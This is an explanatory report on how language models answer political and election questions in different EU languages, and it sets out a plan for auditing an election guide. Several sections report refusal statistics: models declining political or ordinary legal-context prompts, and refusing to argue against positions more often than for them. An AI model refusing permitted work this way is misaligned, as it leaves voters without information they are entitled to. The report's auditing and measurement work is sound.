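One remedy is to train on more text in the neglected languages. Before choosing the mix for EuroLLM-9B's second training phase, its developers tested three mixes on a smaller model, using 80 billion tokens for each. English made up 48%, 40% or 32.5% of the text, and in the 32.5% mix the difference went to the other languages. According to *EuroLLM-9B*, that mix did slightly worse on a test of science questions but best on tests of general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, averaged over 11 EU languages.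 The 11 included Danish and Hungarian but not Irish, Maltese or any Baltic language, so the benefit for the smallest languages is unknown.

The Persian experiment suggests choosing training text selectively. Adding general text had no measurable effect, while removing the sentences that named the relevant subjects lowered accuracy by 14 points. When Oji and colleagues replaced those sentences with neutral ones containing the same names but no facts, accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. For an election guide, a modest collection of Lithuanian manifestos, debates and political news would probably help more than a much larger quantity of Lithuanian shopping pages.

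Developers may have reasons to leave political text out of training data. The Apertus team collected 579 million tokens of Swiss parliamentary records in German, French and Italian, along with court decisions and other Swiss material. It left this collection out of pretraining to keep the process as neutral as possible, but included European Parliament debates as examples of translation. Hakimov and colleagues suggest public broadcasters' archives as another source for small languages, which would add political reporting as well as vocabulary.

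Asking in several languages and combining the answers is an option that needs no training. When Kassner and colleagues took the answer that mBERT gave in the most languages, its accuracy rose from 35.0% in English alone to 41.1%. Taking the most common answer works less well when the fact appears in only one language, because the wrong answers can outnumber the right one. For the Amber League's policy on rents, the Lithuanian answer should carry more weight than the English, German and French answers together.

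With retrieval, a model doesn't have to recall the position, but the language of the question can still affect whether it finds the answer. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. Only the non-English article contained the answer. Three open-weight models with 8 billion parameters found it 12 to 18 points less often when the question was in English. The other five models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, showed little or no difference.

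The larger models were less dependable when the articles disagreed. When Ki and colleagues inserted a conflicting fact into the English article, models tended to follow whichever article was in the language of the question. An election guide that retrieved both an English page with a party's old position and a Lithuanian page with its new one could therefore give opposite answers to the same question asked in the two languages. Further training reduced the preference for the question's language by up to 61.5%, and putting each page's date in the prompt might also help.

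## What instruction tuning and alignment add

A model's pretraining text limits what it can recall about a party. Instruction tuning and alignment affect whether a voter gets an answer, whether the answer takes a side, and which side. Weeber, Ceron and Padó point out in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* that English dominates this later training as well as pretraining. The effects of tuning and alignment may therefore be uneven in other languages.

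Tuning can't explain every gap, since base and tuned models have trouble predicting the speech of the same parties. Its effect is also hard to isolate because most researchers test finished chat models, where a difference between two languages could just as well come from pretraining or the wording of the test.

### Refusals by country and language

Newer models refuse less predictably than Llama 2 Chat, which declined every euandi opinion question until Chalkidis and Brandl changed its instructions. Ricciuti (2025), in *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections*, asked four models to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing politician in ten imaginary national elections. He asked each question 100 times, in English. Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose one, but the other two often refused.

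| Election | GPT-4o refusals | Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusals |
|---|---|---|
| French | 79% | 94% |
| Polish | 93% | 41% |
| Czech | 69% | 19% |
| Swedish | 59% | 10% |
| Spanish | 51% | 1% |
| Dutch | 39% | 5% |
| Romanian | 38% | 0% |
| Italian | 29% | 9% |
| Belgian | 19% | 0% |
| German | 14% | 1% |

The prompts were always in English, so their language can't explain these differences, but the choice of politicians might. The French pair was Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Marine Le Pen, while the German pair was Olaf Scholz and Friedrich Merz, who are both much closer to the centre. Because each country had only one pair, the 100 repetitions show how consistently a model handles that question, not how it treats French politics in general.

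How often a model refuses political questions can also depend on the language. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine models the official booklets for 48 Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and asked for a yes or no vote. With only the short summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in German and 54% in Romansh. Giving it the full text cut its refusals to 13%. Grok 4.20 refused more often with longer texts, 50% to 73% of the time in French and 22% to 27% in German. With the short summaries, the open-weight Mistral Large 3 never refused in German but refused 42% of the time in Romansh.

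Small open-weight models are similarly uneven outside politics. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) used prompts from a test of unnecessary refusals. Adding an opening line about a supreme court raised Llama 3.1 8B's average refusal rate from about 17% to 46% in French and from 16% to 52% in German. The same line affected Apertus strongly in French but much less in German, although its developers trained it on both languages.

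Refusals can also favour one side of an argument. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, asked 11 models to write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. Only 790 of about 74,000 replies were refusals, but models refused to argue against a position 2.9 times as often as they refused to argue for it. The open-weight Aya Expanse 32B refused 29 requests to argue against a position and three to argue for one. An election guide that behaved the same way would more often fail to explain the views of parties that oppose a policy.

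Some refusals come from a separate filter that blocks the model's reply and displays a standard message, rather than from behaviour the model learned in training. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction in its audit of Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages around the 2024 European and US elections. Copilot's web page suggested that Microsoft had added such a filter in May 2024. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* found that ChatGPT refused some questions about the European election when researchers typed them in by hand, but refused none through its programming interface.

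That audit also gives refusal rates by country. ChatGPT refused 17% of the prompts for Ireland and 50% for each of the other four countries, while Copilot refused 50% for Ireland and 25% for each of the others. These figures are doubtful because the audit's overall refusal rates (10% for ChatGPT and 20% for Copilot) are lower than each chatbot's rate for any single country.

A downloaded open-weight model still refuses what it was trained to refuse, but it runs without the filter on the developer's website. Tests of a company's public chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how often its open-weight model refuses.

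### How counting refusals changes a gap

Because a refusal is neither right nor wrong, researchers have to choose how to count it, and their choice can considerably change the measured gap between languages. Mistral Large 3 voted yes on 8 of the 48 Swiss proposals in German, or 17%. In Romansh it voted on only about 28 and said yes to about 23 of them. Barmettler's main results exclude refusals, which makes the Romansh figure 82% and the gap 65 points. Counting refusals as no votes lowers the Romansh figure to 48% and the gap to 31 points.

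For accuracy, the choice can even change which country the model scores higher on. In this invented example, a model is asked 100 agree-or-disagree questions about the parties in each of two countries.

| | Country A | Country B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 51 | |
| Wrong answers | 19 | 9 | |
| Refusals | 5 | 40 | |
| Accuracy with refusals dropped | 80% | 85% | −5 points |
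| Accuracy with refusals as errors | 76% | 51% | +25 points |
| Accuracy with a coin toss for each refusal | 78.5% | 71% | +7.5 points |

If refusals count as errors, accuracy is the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. For country B, that is 0.60 × 0.85 = 51%.

The model's answers about country B are correct 85% of the time, but a voter who asks a question will get a correct answer only 51% of the time. Neither figure measures how much the model has learned. If it had answered all 100 questions, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 51% to 91%. As with neutral replies, excluding refusals makes a model look more accurate than it is when it declines the questions it would have got wrong.

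To measure a gap between languages, researchers can limit the comparison to questions that the model answered in both. This keeps the questions the same for both languages, but the result doesn't cover questions the model refused in either one.

### Taking a side in German and English

A refusal can also look like an ordinary answer. When Dormuth and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 for its view of the Wahl-O-Mat statements, it replied that it was neutral because an AI cannot give personal opinions. A program that records only the word "neutral" would treat this as a position between the parties.

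In *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, an early comparison of languages, Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024) gave five open-weight models the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2024 European election, in the original German and in English. Most models took a clear position more often in German than in English. Llama 2 7B was neutral about almost everything in English, so the questionnaire could not match it with any party. Rettenberger and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have worked mainly in English. The newer and larger Llama 3 70B was never neutral in either language.

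Those models are now old, and a follow-up from the same group, *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite pattern. It tested the Llama and Mistral models again, along with two newer ones, on the 38 statements for Germany's 2025 federal election. Most models were more neutral in German. S1, a reasoning model, gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English. Only DeepSeek R1 was more neutral in English.

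The statements and the required answer format both changed between the two tests, and either could have caused the reversal. There is no good evidence that open-weight models are generally more cautious in one language than in the other.

A model forced to answer yes or no can't choose a neutral option, but it may default to one of the two answers. In German, Mistral Large 3 rejected 78% of the Swiss proposals for which yes was the progressive vote and 88% of those for which yes was the conservative vote. Barmettler interprets this as an aversion to change, not a political leaning. In Romansh, the same model approved most of the proposals it voted on. If these tendencies carried over to questions about parties, they would distort party scores in opposite directions in the two languages.

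### Whether opinions transfer between languages

Weeber and colleagues provide the best evidence on how English training affects other languages because they changed the tuning itself. Six of their 15 chat models passed enough of the wording tests, and they first compared these six on 239 statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

Overall, the six models' opinions in the other four languages did not differ significantly from those in English. Most of the models leaned left in every language. Their answers did differ on particular issues, though. On average, answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than those in English.

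Similar opinions in five languages could be a coincidence, so Weeber and colleagues gave two of the models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, further political training in English only. They used 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos. Their training method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts a model's weights to favour a preferred reply over a rejected reply to the same prompt. To make a left-wing version of each model, they preferred replies that agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones. They reversed these preferences to make a right-wing version.

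The answers shifted by similar amounts in all five languages. If the opinions in each language were separate, only the English answers should have shifted. The differences between languages were not significant in the retrained Phi-3.5, and in the right-wing version of Llama 3.1 they were significant only for the welfare state.

This is strong evidence that the effects of political tuning in English can spread to other large Western European languages. They may not spread to Lithuanian or Maltese, which the study did not include. Both retrained models were also small.

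Other researchers have found larger language effects in finished models. In the German test, Exler and colleagues divided the seats of an imaginary parliament according to how well each party's positions matched a model's answers, then scored the model from −100% (every seat to the most left-wing party) to 100% (every seat to the most right-wing one). Switching between German and English moved a model by 3.5 points on average. Some models moved left and others right, so the average leaning hardly changed, from 13.5% left of centre in German to 15.0% in English. Model size made a bigger difference. The smallest models averaged about 9% left of centre and the largest about 22%.

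The Swiss referendums produced much larger differences, but only in some models. The table leaves out refusals.

| Model | Same vote in all four languages | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

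The booklets were official translations, so poor translation is an unlikely cause. Llama behaved differently in Italian, so such differences aren't limited to small languages. The models' shifts between German and French did not match the actual voting differences between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons.

### How the effect of language depends on the question

Opinions that are similar on average can still differ on individual questions. Amayuelas and colleagues measured this by comparing each model's neutral writing with its own arguments. For every combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages in favour, ten against and ten from neutral prompts. They turned the passages into embeddings and trained a simple classifier to distinguish those in favour from those against. The classifier then scored the neutral passages, giving higher scores to those that read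 more like the arguments in favour.

Differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Language alone accounted for 1.0%, and the combination of language and topic for 6.4%. The choice of model, including its combinations with language and topic, accounted for about 1.4%.

English and German show the pattern. The scores are averages for the 11 models, relative to each topic's average across all 16 languages.

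| Topic | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare access | −0.70 | +0.32 |
| Immigration | −0.45 | +0.43 |
| Climate change | +0.28 | −0.20 |
| Social media policies | +0.37 | 0.00 |

Neutral passages about immigration leaned further towards the case in favour in German than in English, while those about climate change leaned further towards it in English. Averaged over all 14 topics, the two languages differ by only about 0.13. Weeber and colleagues also found that language made little difference overall but some difference on the environment. However, the direction is not dependable, since they found more support for environmental protection in German than in English, the opposite of the climate change scores here.

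Translation may also contribute to the language effect. Amayuelas and colleagues used the same translation of the prompts for every model in each language, so a poorly chosen phrase could have shifted all the models' scores together. Replacing one word in the prompt with a near-synonym moved the score by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language, so wording could explain part of the effect but probably not all of it.

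An overall language score for political leaning would hide most of these differences, because it could be close to zero even for a model that gives German and English speakers noticeably different accounts of immigration.

### Votes in three national parliaments

Parliamentary votes offer far more questions than a voting advice application. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on real proposals from the Netherlands, Spain and Norway (which is outside the EU). They kept only the part of each proposal that called for action, to avoid persuasive language.

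| Parliament | Proposals | Parties | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 | 15 | 2022–2024 |
| Norway | 10,584 | 9 | 2018–2024 |
| Spain | 2,480 | 10 | 2016–2025 |

In all three countries, the models voted most like left-wing and green parties and least like conservative and far-right ones. Chen and colleagues also placed models and parties on the same map, using experts' ratings of the parties' economic and social views. The models were close to the centre-left on economics in the Netherlands, somewhat further left in Norway and slightly further right in Spain. On social questions, they were much less progressive than the Dutch parties whose economic views they shared.

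The differences between countries cannot be attributed to country alone, because the prompts were in different languages (Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish) and each parliament voted on different proposals. The models were mostly small and are now old, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. A tendency to vote in favour could also distort the agreement scores. The Norwegian model NorskGPT and the Spanish model Aguila-7B followed the same general pattern as the other models, so further training for a country did not produce distinctly national positions.

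Chen and colleagues then tested whether a party's name alone could change a model's vote. They attributed each proposal to every party in turn and compared the results with the model's votes when no party was mentioned:

name effect = % supported with the party's name − % supported without a name

If a model supports 60% of the proposals when no party is named and 52% when they appear to come from the Dutch conservative party VVD, the effect of the name is −8 percentage points. The proposals are otherwise identical, so only the name can explain the change.

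Most models became less supportive of a proposal when the party named was conservative or far-right, especially Llama 3 8B and the GPT models. Some exceptions had little to do with ideology. Mistral 7B reacted negatively to nearly every Norwegian party, and Llama 2 7B became more supportive of proposals from all the Spanish parties.

### A political leaning or missing knowledge

A leaning matters for accuracy if a model attributes its own position to a party. Suppose it does this for a share w of the questions and otherwise recalls the party's position with accuracy k. If the party shares the model's position on a share s of the statements, then:

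accuracy = (1 − w) × k + w × s

If k = 85% and w = 20%, accuracy is 86% for a party that shares the model's position on 90% of statements and 74% for one that shares it on 30%. This 12-point party gap appears even though the model has equally accurate information about both parties.

Missing knowledge could produce the same two scores. To tell the explanations apart, researchers can ask for the model's own position on each statement and then split the results according to whether the party shares it. In the simplest version of each explanation, the results would look like this:

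| Explanation | Party | Position shared | Position not shared | All statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning | Near | 88% | 68% | 86% |
| Leaning | Distant | 88% | 68% | 74% |
| Missing knowledge | Near | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Missing knowledge | Distant | 74% | 74% | 74% |

If the model's leaning causes the errors, they will be concentrated on statements where the party and the model disagree. If the model simply knows less about the distant party, it will also make more errors on statements where they agree. Real results would be less clear-cut, and 30 statements are too few to distinguish these explanations, since a party that shares the model's position on 90% of them disagrees with it on only three.

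A simple left or right leaning does not explain the existing results. Mixtral was the most left-leaning of the six models that Weeber and colleagues compared, but in Chalkidis's test it was much more accurate about the far-right AfD than about the centre-right CDU. Yang and colleagues interpret the models' vote predictions as evidence of a left and centrist bias, which was stronger in the open-weight models. Yet the models predicted the votes of far-right members better than those of far-left members.

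A leaning could still contribute in a less obvious way. A model might answer as if a far-right party opposes every statement the model itself agrees with. That would often be correct for the AfD and less often for the CDU. The errors would then fall on statements where the party and the model agree, so the same breakdown would show them.

Adding a quotation to the prompt, as in the earlier reasoning tests, helps reveal missing knowledge. Researchers can also attribute the same quotation to a different party. The correct reading of the quotation stays the same, so any change in the model's answer must come from the party's name. However, this test can't show whether the change reflects a bias against the party or a fixed association between the party and certain positions.

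The most direct test would be to shift a model's political leaning and measure its knowledge again. Weeber and colleagues have made left-wing and right-wing versions of two models, but tested only the models' opinions. If a right-wing version became more accurate about conservative parties and less accurate about left-wing ones, without having learned anything new about either, the leaning would be responsible. The training used to shift the leaning would have to leave out party manifestos, because they could also teach the model the positions it will be tested on.

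## Auditing a model for citizens of different member states

An audit checks whether a particular service is good enough for its users. In the EU, those users ask questions in different languages, vote under different national rules and choose between parties that may be unknown abroad. Several organisations have audited commercial chatbots around European elections, and their experience is useful for auditing an open-weight model.

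### The 2024 European election audit

In March 2024, Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that promotes democracy, tested four commercial chatbots on questions a voter might ask before that June's European Parliament elections (*Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?*, 2024). The researchers put ten questions to each chatbot in ten languages, pairing each language with one member state. Six questions were about voting, such as how to register. The other four tested political neutrality, for example by asking which party a voter worried about immigration should choose.

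| Chatbot | Acceptable | Partly wrong | Wrong | No answer | Errors as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4 | 78 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 70 | 16 | 5 | 9 | 23% |
| Copilot | 73 | 15 | 12 | 0 | 27% |
| Gemini | 39 | 15 | 12 | 34 | 41% |

Gemini and Copilot each gave 27 wrong or partly wrong answers to 100 questions. But Gemini answered only 66 of the questions, so a larger share of its answers were wrong or partly wrong.

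The graders judged answers by the harm they might do, so they accepted vague replies as long as nothing in them was inaccurate. That suits an audit of misinformation, but an "acceptable" answer isn't always useful. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 70 even though the researchers found that its answers were often too vague to be informative.

The worst results were in Portuguese and Turkish. The audit can't show whether the language was the cause, because changing the language also changed the country being asked about. One question asked how to register to vote by post, which is straightforward in a country with postal voting but misleading in one without it. Portugal had none, yet three of the four chatbots explained how to register anyway. Asking about Portugal in English as well would have shown whether using Portuguese made the answers worse.

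The organisation repeated the five questions about voting procedures in late May (*When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*, 2024). Gemini now refused every question in every language. Copilot gave 21 wrong or partly wrong answers in March and 11 in May, but it answered all 50 questions in March and only 30 in May. The error rate among its answers therefore fell only from 42% to 37%, a difference that could easily be chance. ChatGPT 4 made 14 errors and the newer GPT-4o made 12.

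Some errors suggest that the language of a question led a chatbot to the wrong country or the wrong kind of election. Questions in Turkish sometimes produced information about Turkey's elections. When asked how to register to vote in Ireland, ChatGPT 4 linked to a British registration site. Copilot gave German users a complaints deadline taken from an article about electing staff representatives in companies.

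### Audits since 2024

The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* (2024) includes a question about how many members voters would elect to the European Parliament. The question works well in any language because the answer, 720, was the same everywhere. GPT-4o gave the old figure of 705 in German and Italian but not in French or Spanish. Knowledge of national politics can't explain that difference, but chance might, and so might the researchers' apparent location, which they changed with each language.

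Democracy Reporting International reviewed chatbots again before Germany's federal election in February 2025. *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) reports that misleading content was significantly more common in German than in English. The German and English questions both concerned Germany's election, so this is better evidence of a language gap than the 2024 audit provided. The chatbots also covered left-wing parties' positions less fully than those of centre-right and far-right parties.

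By October 2025, Gemini and Copilot were answering election questions again, so a May 2024 audit that found Gemini refused every election question would have been out of date.

Public broadcasters ran a much larger test in June and July 2025, described in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) by the EBU, the alliance of European public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of more than 3,000 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, according to the full BBC/EBU report. DW, which took part, reports that 20% contained major factual errors.

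The EBU (2025) concluded that the problem was not tied to language, market or assistant, meaning that it appeared across all of them, though not necessarily at the same rate. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants had them in fewer than 25%. Rates could also differ a lot between languages, but differences in how strictly each country's journalists graded would make this variation hard to measure.

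National authorities have also started testing chatbots. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established voting advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA ranked first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) reports that fifteen parties held seats in parliament at the time.

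The authority tested chatbots again before the March 2026 municipal elections and warned that they ignored local parties, NL Times reported. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth* reports that fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party, but it is a software company's blog post and so a weak source for the figure. The two Dutch tests show why an audit should include small parties. But they measured recommendations in one country, so they provide no evidence about language, and a missing recommendation does not show that the chatbot had a party's policies wrong.

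### A plan for Lithuania, Malta and Germany

A newspaper group that wants to run an election guide on an open-weight model in Lithuania, Malta and Germany should first choose test questions that its readers are likely to ask. In a Dutch survey reported in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. Other readers will ask what a party wants or how to vote from abroad. Questions about parties and procedures have right answers, so they form the core of the accuracy test. To test how the guide handles requests for advice, the group can count how often it recommends each party and how often it refers the reader to a voting advice application.

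| Task | Lithuania | Malta | Germany | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party's position, given only its name | 6 parties × 40 statements = 240 | 4 × 40 = 160 | 6 × 40 = 240 | 640 |
| A party's position, with a passage from its programme | 60 | 40 | 60 | 160 |
| Election rules and dates | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| All items | 320 | 220 | 320 | 860 |

The group then asks every item in Lithuanian, Maltese, German and English, which makes 3,440 questions. Combinations that few voters will ever use, such as questions about German parties asked in Maltese, make it possible to separate the effect of the language from that of the country. The group includes English because many Maltese readers will use it and it allows comparison with published results.

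Twenty of the 40 policy statements should be the same in all three countries, so that the results can be compared. Local journalists or political scientists should write the other 20, about issues voters in their country are arguing over. They should also write the questions about election rules, because a generic question can miss what matters locally. For example, when Democracy Reporting International asked chatbots whether people should vote, none mentioned that voting is compulsory in Greece, Belgium, Luxembourg and Bulgaria.

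One native speaker translates each item and another checks it against the original, looking especially for reversed meanings. Passages from party programmes stay in their original language, because the guide will have to read them that way. The model answers the statements that accompany each party's ten passages both with the passages and from the party's name alone, which helps to distinguish missing knowledge from misreading.

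The audit should include at least two parties per country that have no seats in the national parliament. Malta has fewer parties, so the plan includes four there. Dropping small parties in other countries to compensate would be a mistake, because a model's training data is most likely to cover the large ones.

The group asks each question in three wordings and runs each wording twice, reversing the order of the answer options the second time. That produces 3,440 × 6 = 20,640 replies. A program can score the 19,200 replies about party positions, but people check a sample in each language and have to grade the 1,440 open-ended replies about election rules.

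Every reply then goes into one category: right, partly right, wrong, too vague to use, refused or malformed. Malformed replies include those in the wrong language and those that stop before reaching an answer. The BBC/EBU toolkit for assessing news assistants similarly lists refusals and inappropriate language as separate problems. It also lists excessive sensitivity to wording, which the group can measure by counting how often the three wordings lead to different answers.

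The group should test the model first without any documents, then with the party programmes and official pages that the guide will use. If it adds web search, it should run a third test and save a copy of every page the model retrieves. It should also record the exact model file, any compression of the weights, the system prompt and the randomness settings. The group can keep an open-weight model unchanged for as long as it likes, which is an advantage over a commercial chatbot. If it changes any part of this setup, it should repeat the test with some new questions, in case the old ones are now in training data.

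### Reading the results

| Gap | Example comparison | What stays the same | Positions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Lithuanian parties, in Lithuanian and in English | Parties and statements | 240 in each language |
| Country | Lithuanian and German parties, both in English | Language and the 20 shared statements | 120 in each country |
| Party | Two Lithuanian parties, both in Lithuanian | Language, country and statements | 40 for each party |

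Under assumptions like those in the earlier sample-size examples, this plan would usually detect a language gap of about 12 points for Lithuania, a country gap of about 14 points and a party gap of about 25 points. Most of the 20,640 replies are repeats, so the test is less precise than it would be with 20,640 independent replies.

Here are some invented results for the name-only questions:

| | Lithuanian | Maltese | German | English |
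|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian parties | 74% | 60% | 73% | 76% |
| Maltese parties | 66% | 59% | 70% | 75% |
| German parties | 76% | 63% | 84% | 83% |

The average is 72%, but almost no reader gets a result close to that. A German reader asking in German gets 84%, and a Maltese reader asking in Maltese gets 59%. Questions asked in Maltese score low for every country, while English questions about Maltese parties do fairly well. The model's main weakness is therefore the Maltese language rather than Maltese politics, and the group could try translating questions into English before the model answers them. If the English questions about Maltese parties had also scored 59%, translation would not have helped, and the guide would have needed better documents about those parties.

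The published report should therefore give the lowest language score and the lowest party score next to the average, with the number of refusals for each. The group should decide beforehand which scores are too low for launch. Otherwise, once the Maltese version is ready, the group will be tempted to justify a score of 59%. The standard should be much stricter for election rules than for party positions, because a wrong registration deadline can stop someone from voting.

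### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union to respect linguistic diversity, and Article 21 prohibits discrimination based on language. Article 41 guarantees that EU institutions reply in the official language a citizen writes in. The Charter binds EU bodies, and member states only when they apply EU law. If the European Commission launched a chatbot that was much worse in Maltese than in German, a citizen would have a serious argument against it, but the Charter would give them little to use directly against a newspaper that launched a similar chatbot.

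Article 53 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template for the summary covers the languages in the data. An auditor can use this to judge whether to expect problems in Maltese, for example, but the template doesn't require anyone to test for them.

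Developers who release a model under a genuinely open licence, with its weights and architecture public, do not have to provide the first two items, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. None of these provisions mentions testing by language.

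Published documentation is unlikely to fill the gap. Dalerci and colleagues scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions, and totals ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42. Information about measures against bias was particularly poor. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models scored only slightly higher than those that had not.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test a model itself to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. An error rate twice as high in Lithuanian as in English would not, on its own, clearly count as non-compliance or a systemic risk.

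Stricter rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those intended to influence how people vote. The word "intended" makes it hard to tell which systems are covered. A tool that tells people which party to choose seems to qualify, but the maker of a guide that explains party programmes could say that the guide only informs. The Dutch data protection authority believes AI voting advice should meet the high-risk requirements, according to its statement in Security Management's *AP waarschuwt*.

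Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. The data used to develop and test it must also suit the place where people will use it. A company selling such a tool in Malta would struggle to defend testing it only in English, although the Act doesn't say so explicitly. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for this type of system.

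The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring attention to language. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to elections and take account of "specific regional or linguistic aspects", including those specific to one member state. The Commission's non-binding 2024 election guidelines recommend that these companies measure and keep monitoring the factual accuracy of AI answers about elections, and direct users to official sources. A newspaper's election guide would have far too few users to fall under Article 34.

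No EU law explicitly requires testing how accurately a chatbot answers political questions in each language. But Article 42 of the Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated content moderation separately for each official language. Lawmakers could require the same reporting for chatbots that answer questions about elections.

### Who answers for an adapted open model

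An election guide may involve three organisations. One develops an open-weight model, another trains it further on Lithuanian text, and a newspaper adds party programmes and puts the result on its website. If the guide then includes a made-up policy, each organisation can plausibly blame another.

The AI Act places duties for a model on its original developer. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible as a developer only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Even then, its duties cover only the modification.

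Hardly anyone adapting a model to a small language will reach that threshold. For a model of unchanged size, the computing power needed is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens, so reaching a third of the original computing power for Apertus, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about five trillion. By the earlier estimate, its training mix contains about 16 billion tokens of Lithuanian text, or 0.1% of the total. A company could train Apertus on all of that text again and substantially change how it answers Lithuanians without taking on any of a developer's duties.

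The newspaper's legal obligations depend on what the guide is for. If the guide counts as high-risk, whoever offers it under their own name must meet the high-risk requirements, even if someone else made the model. A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a voting adviser can become responsible in the same way. If the guide isn't high-risk, the Act requires little more than telling people they are dealing with an AI. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software put on the market after December 9, 2026, but they provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a vote based on wrong information.

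Before the 2026 Dutch municipal elections, local media reported that AI voting guides in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen contained errors, including parties that did not exist. One of the guides, keus.nl, ran on Anthropic's Claude. The interior minister told parliament that no Dutch authority had the power to act against such guides for being unreliable, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026). The minister advised parties that found mistakes to contact the makers.

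The creator of keus.nl took it offline voluntarily, saying it had been an interesting experiment but still had too many flaws, according to the Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker* (2026). If the creator had refused, Anthropic could at least have cut off access to Claude, but nobody could have cut off access to an open-weight model running on the creator's own computer.

It is probably fairest to make each organisation responsible for what it can test. The developer can publish results by language for the original model. The company that adapts the model can publish results from before and after its own training, including for languages it didn't train on, since an improvement in Lithuanian could come with a decline in Latvian. Only the newspaper knows the final prompt, the documents and the readers, so it should be responsible for whether the guide works in every language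 it offers. A small volunteer project may not have the resources to test so many languages, but it can offer fewer.

There is also a case for public oversight, although governments have reason to be careful. The Dutch government had stayed out of voting advice to remain neutral in elections, and began reconsidering only when AI guides spread. An independent regulator or a group of universities could run the tests without a minister deciding which answers about political parties are correct.

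### What language testing costs, and the alternatives

Testing mainly requires people's time. Suppose two experts each spend 15 minutes on every party position, each translation takes 10 minutes plus 5 for checking, and grading an open-ended reply takes 3 minutes. The plan has 80 different policy statements and 180 versions of the questions about election rules, each needing three translations.

| Work | Amount | Hours |
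|---|---|---|
| Recording party positions | 640 positions × 2 experts | 320 |
| Translating and checking | 260 texts × 3 languages | 195 |
| Grading open-ended replies | 1,440 replies | 72 |
| Total | | 587 |

That is about 15 weeks' work for one person, not counting the time to write the questions or choose the passages. Computing is cheap by comparison. At 500 tokens each, the prompts total about 10 million tokens, which would cost about $10 at GLM-5.2's price, plus the cost of generating the replies. Retesting a new version with the same questions needs only the 72 hours of grading. Adding a language takes about 83 hours, so going from four languages to all 24 would take roughly 1,660.

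An organisation could reduce the amount of testing by screening languages first. Fifty questions with the same answer in every member state, such as the number of seats in the European Parliament, would make only 1,200 questions across 24 languages. If the model did badly in a language, that language would need a full test or should no longer be offered. A good result would not be enough to approve a language, because a model can know the size of the Parliament without knowing Latvia's parties.

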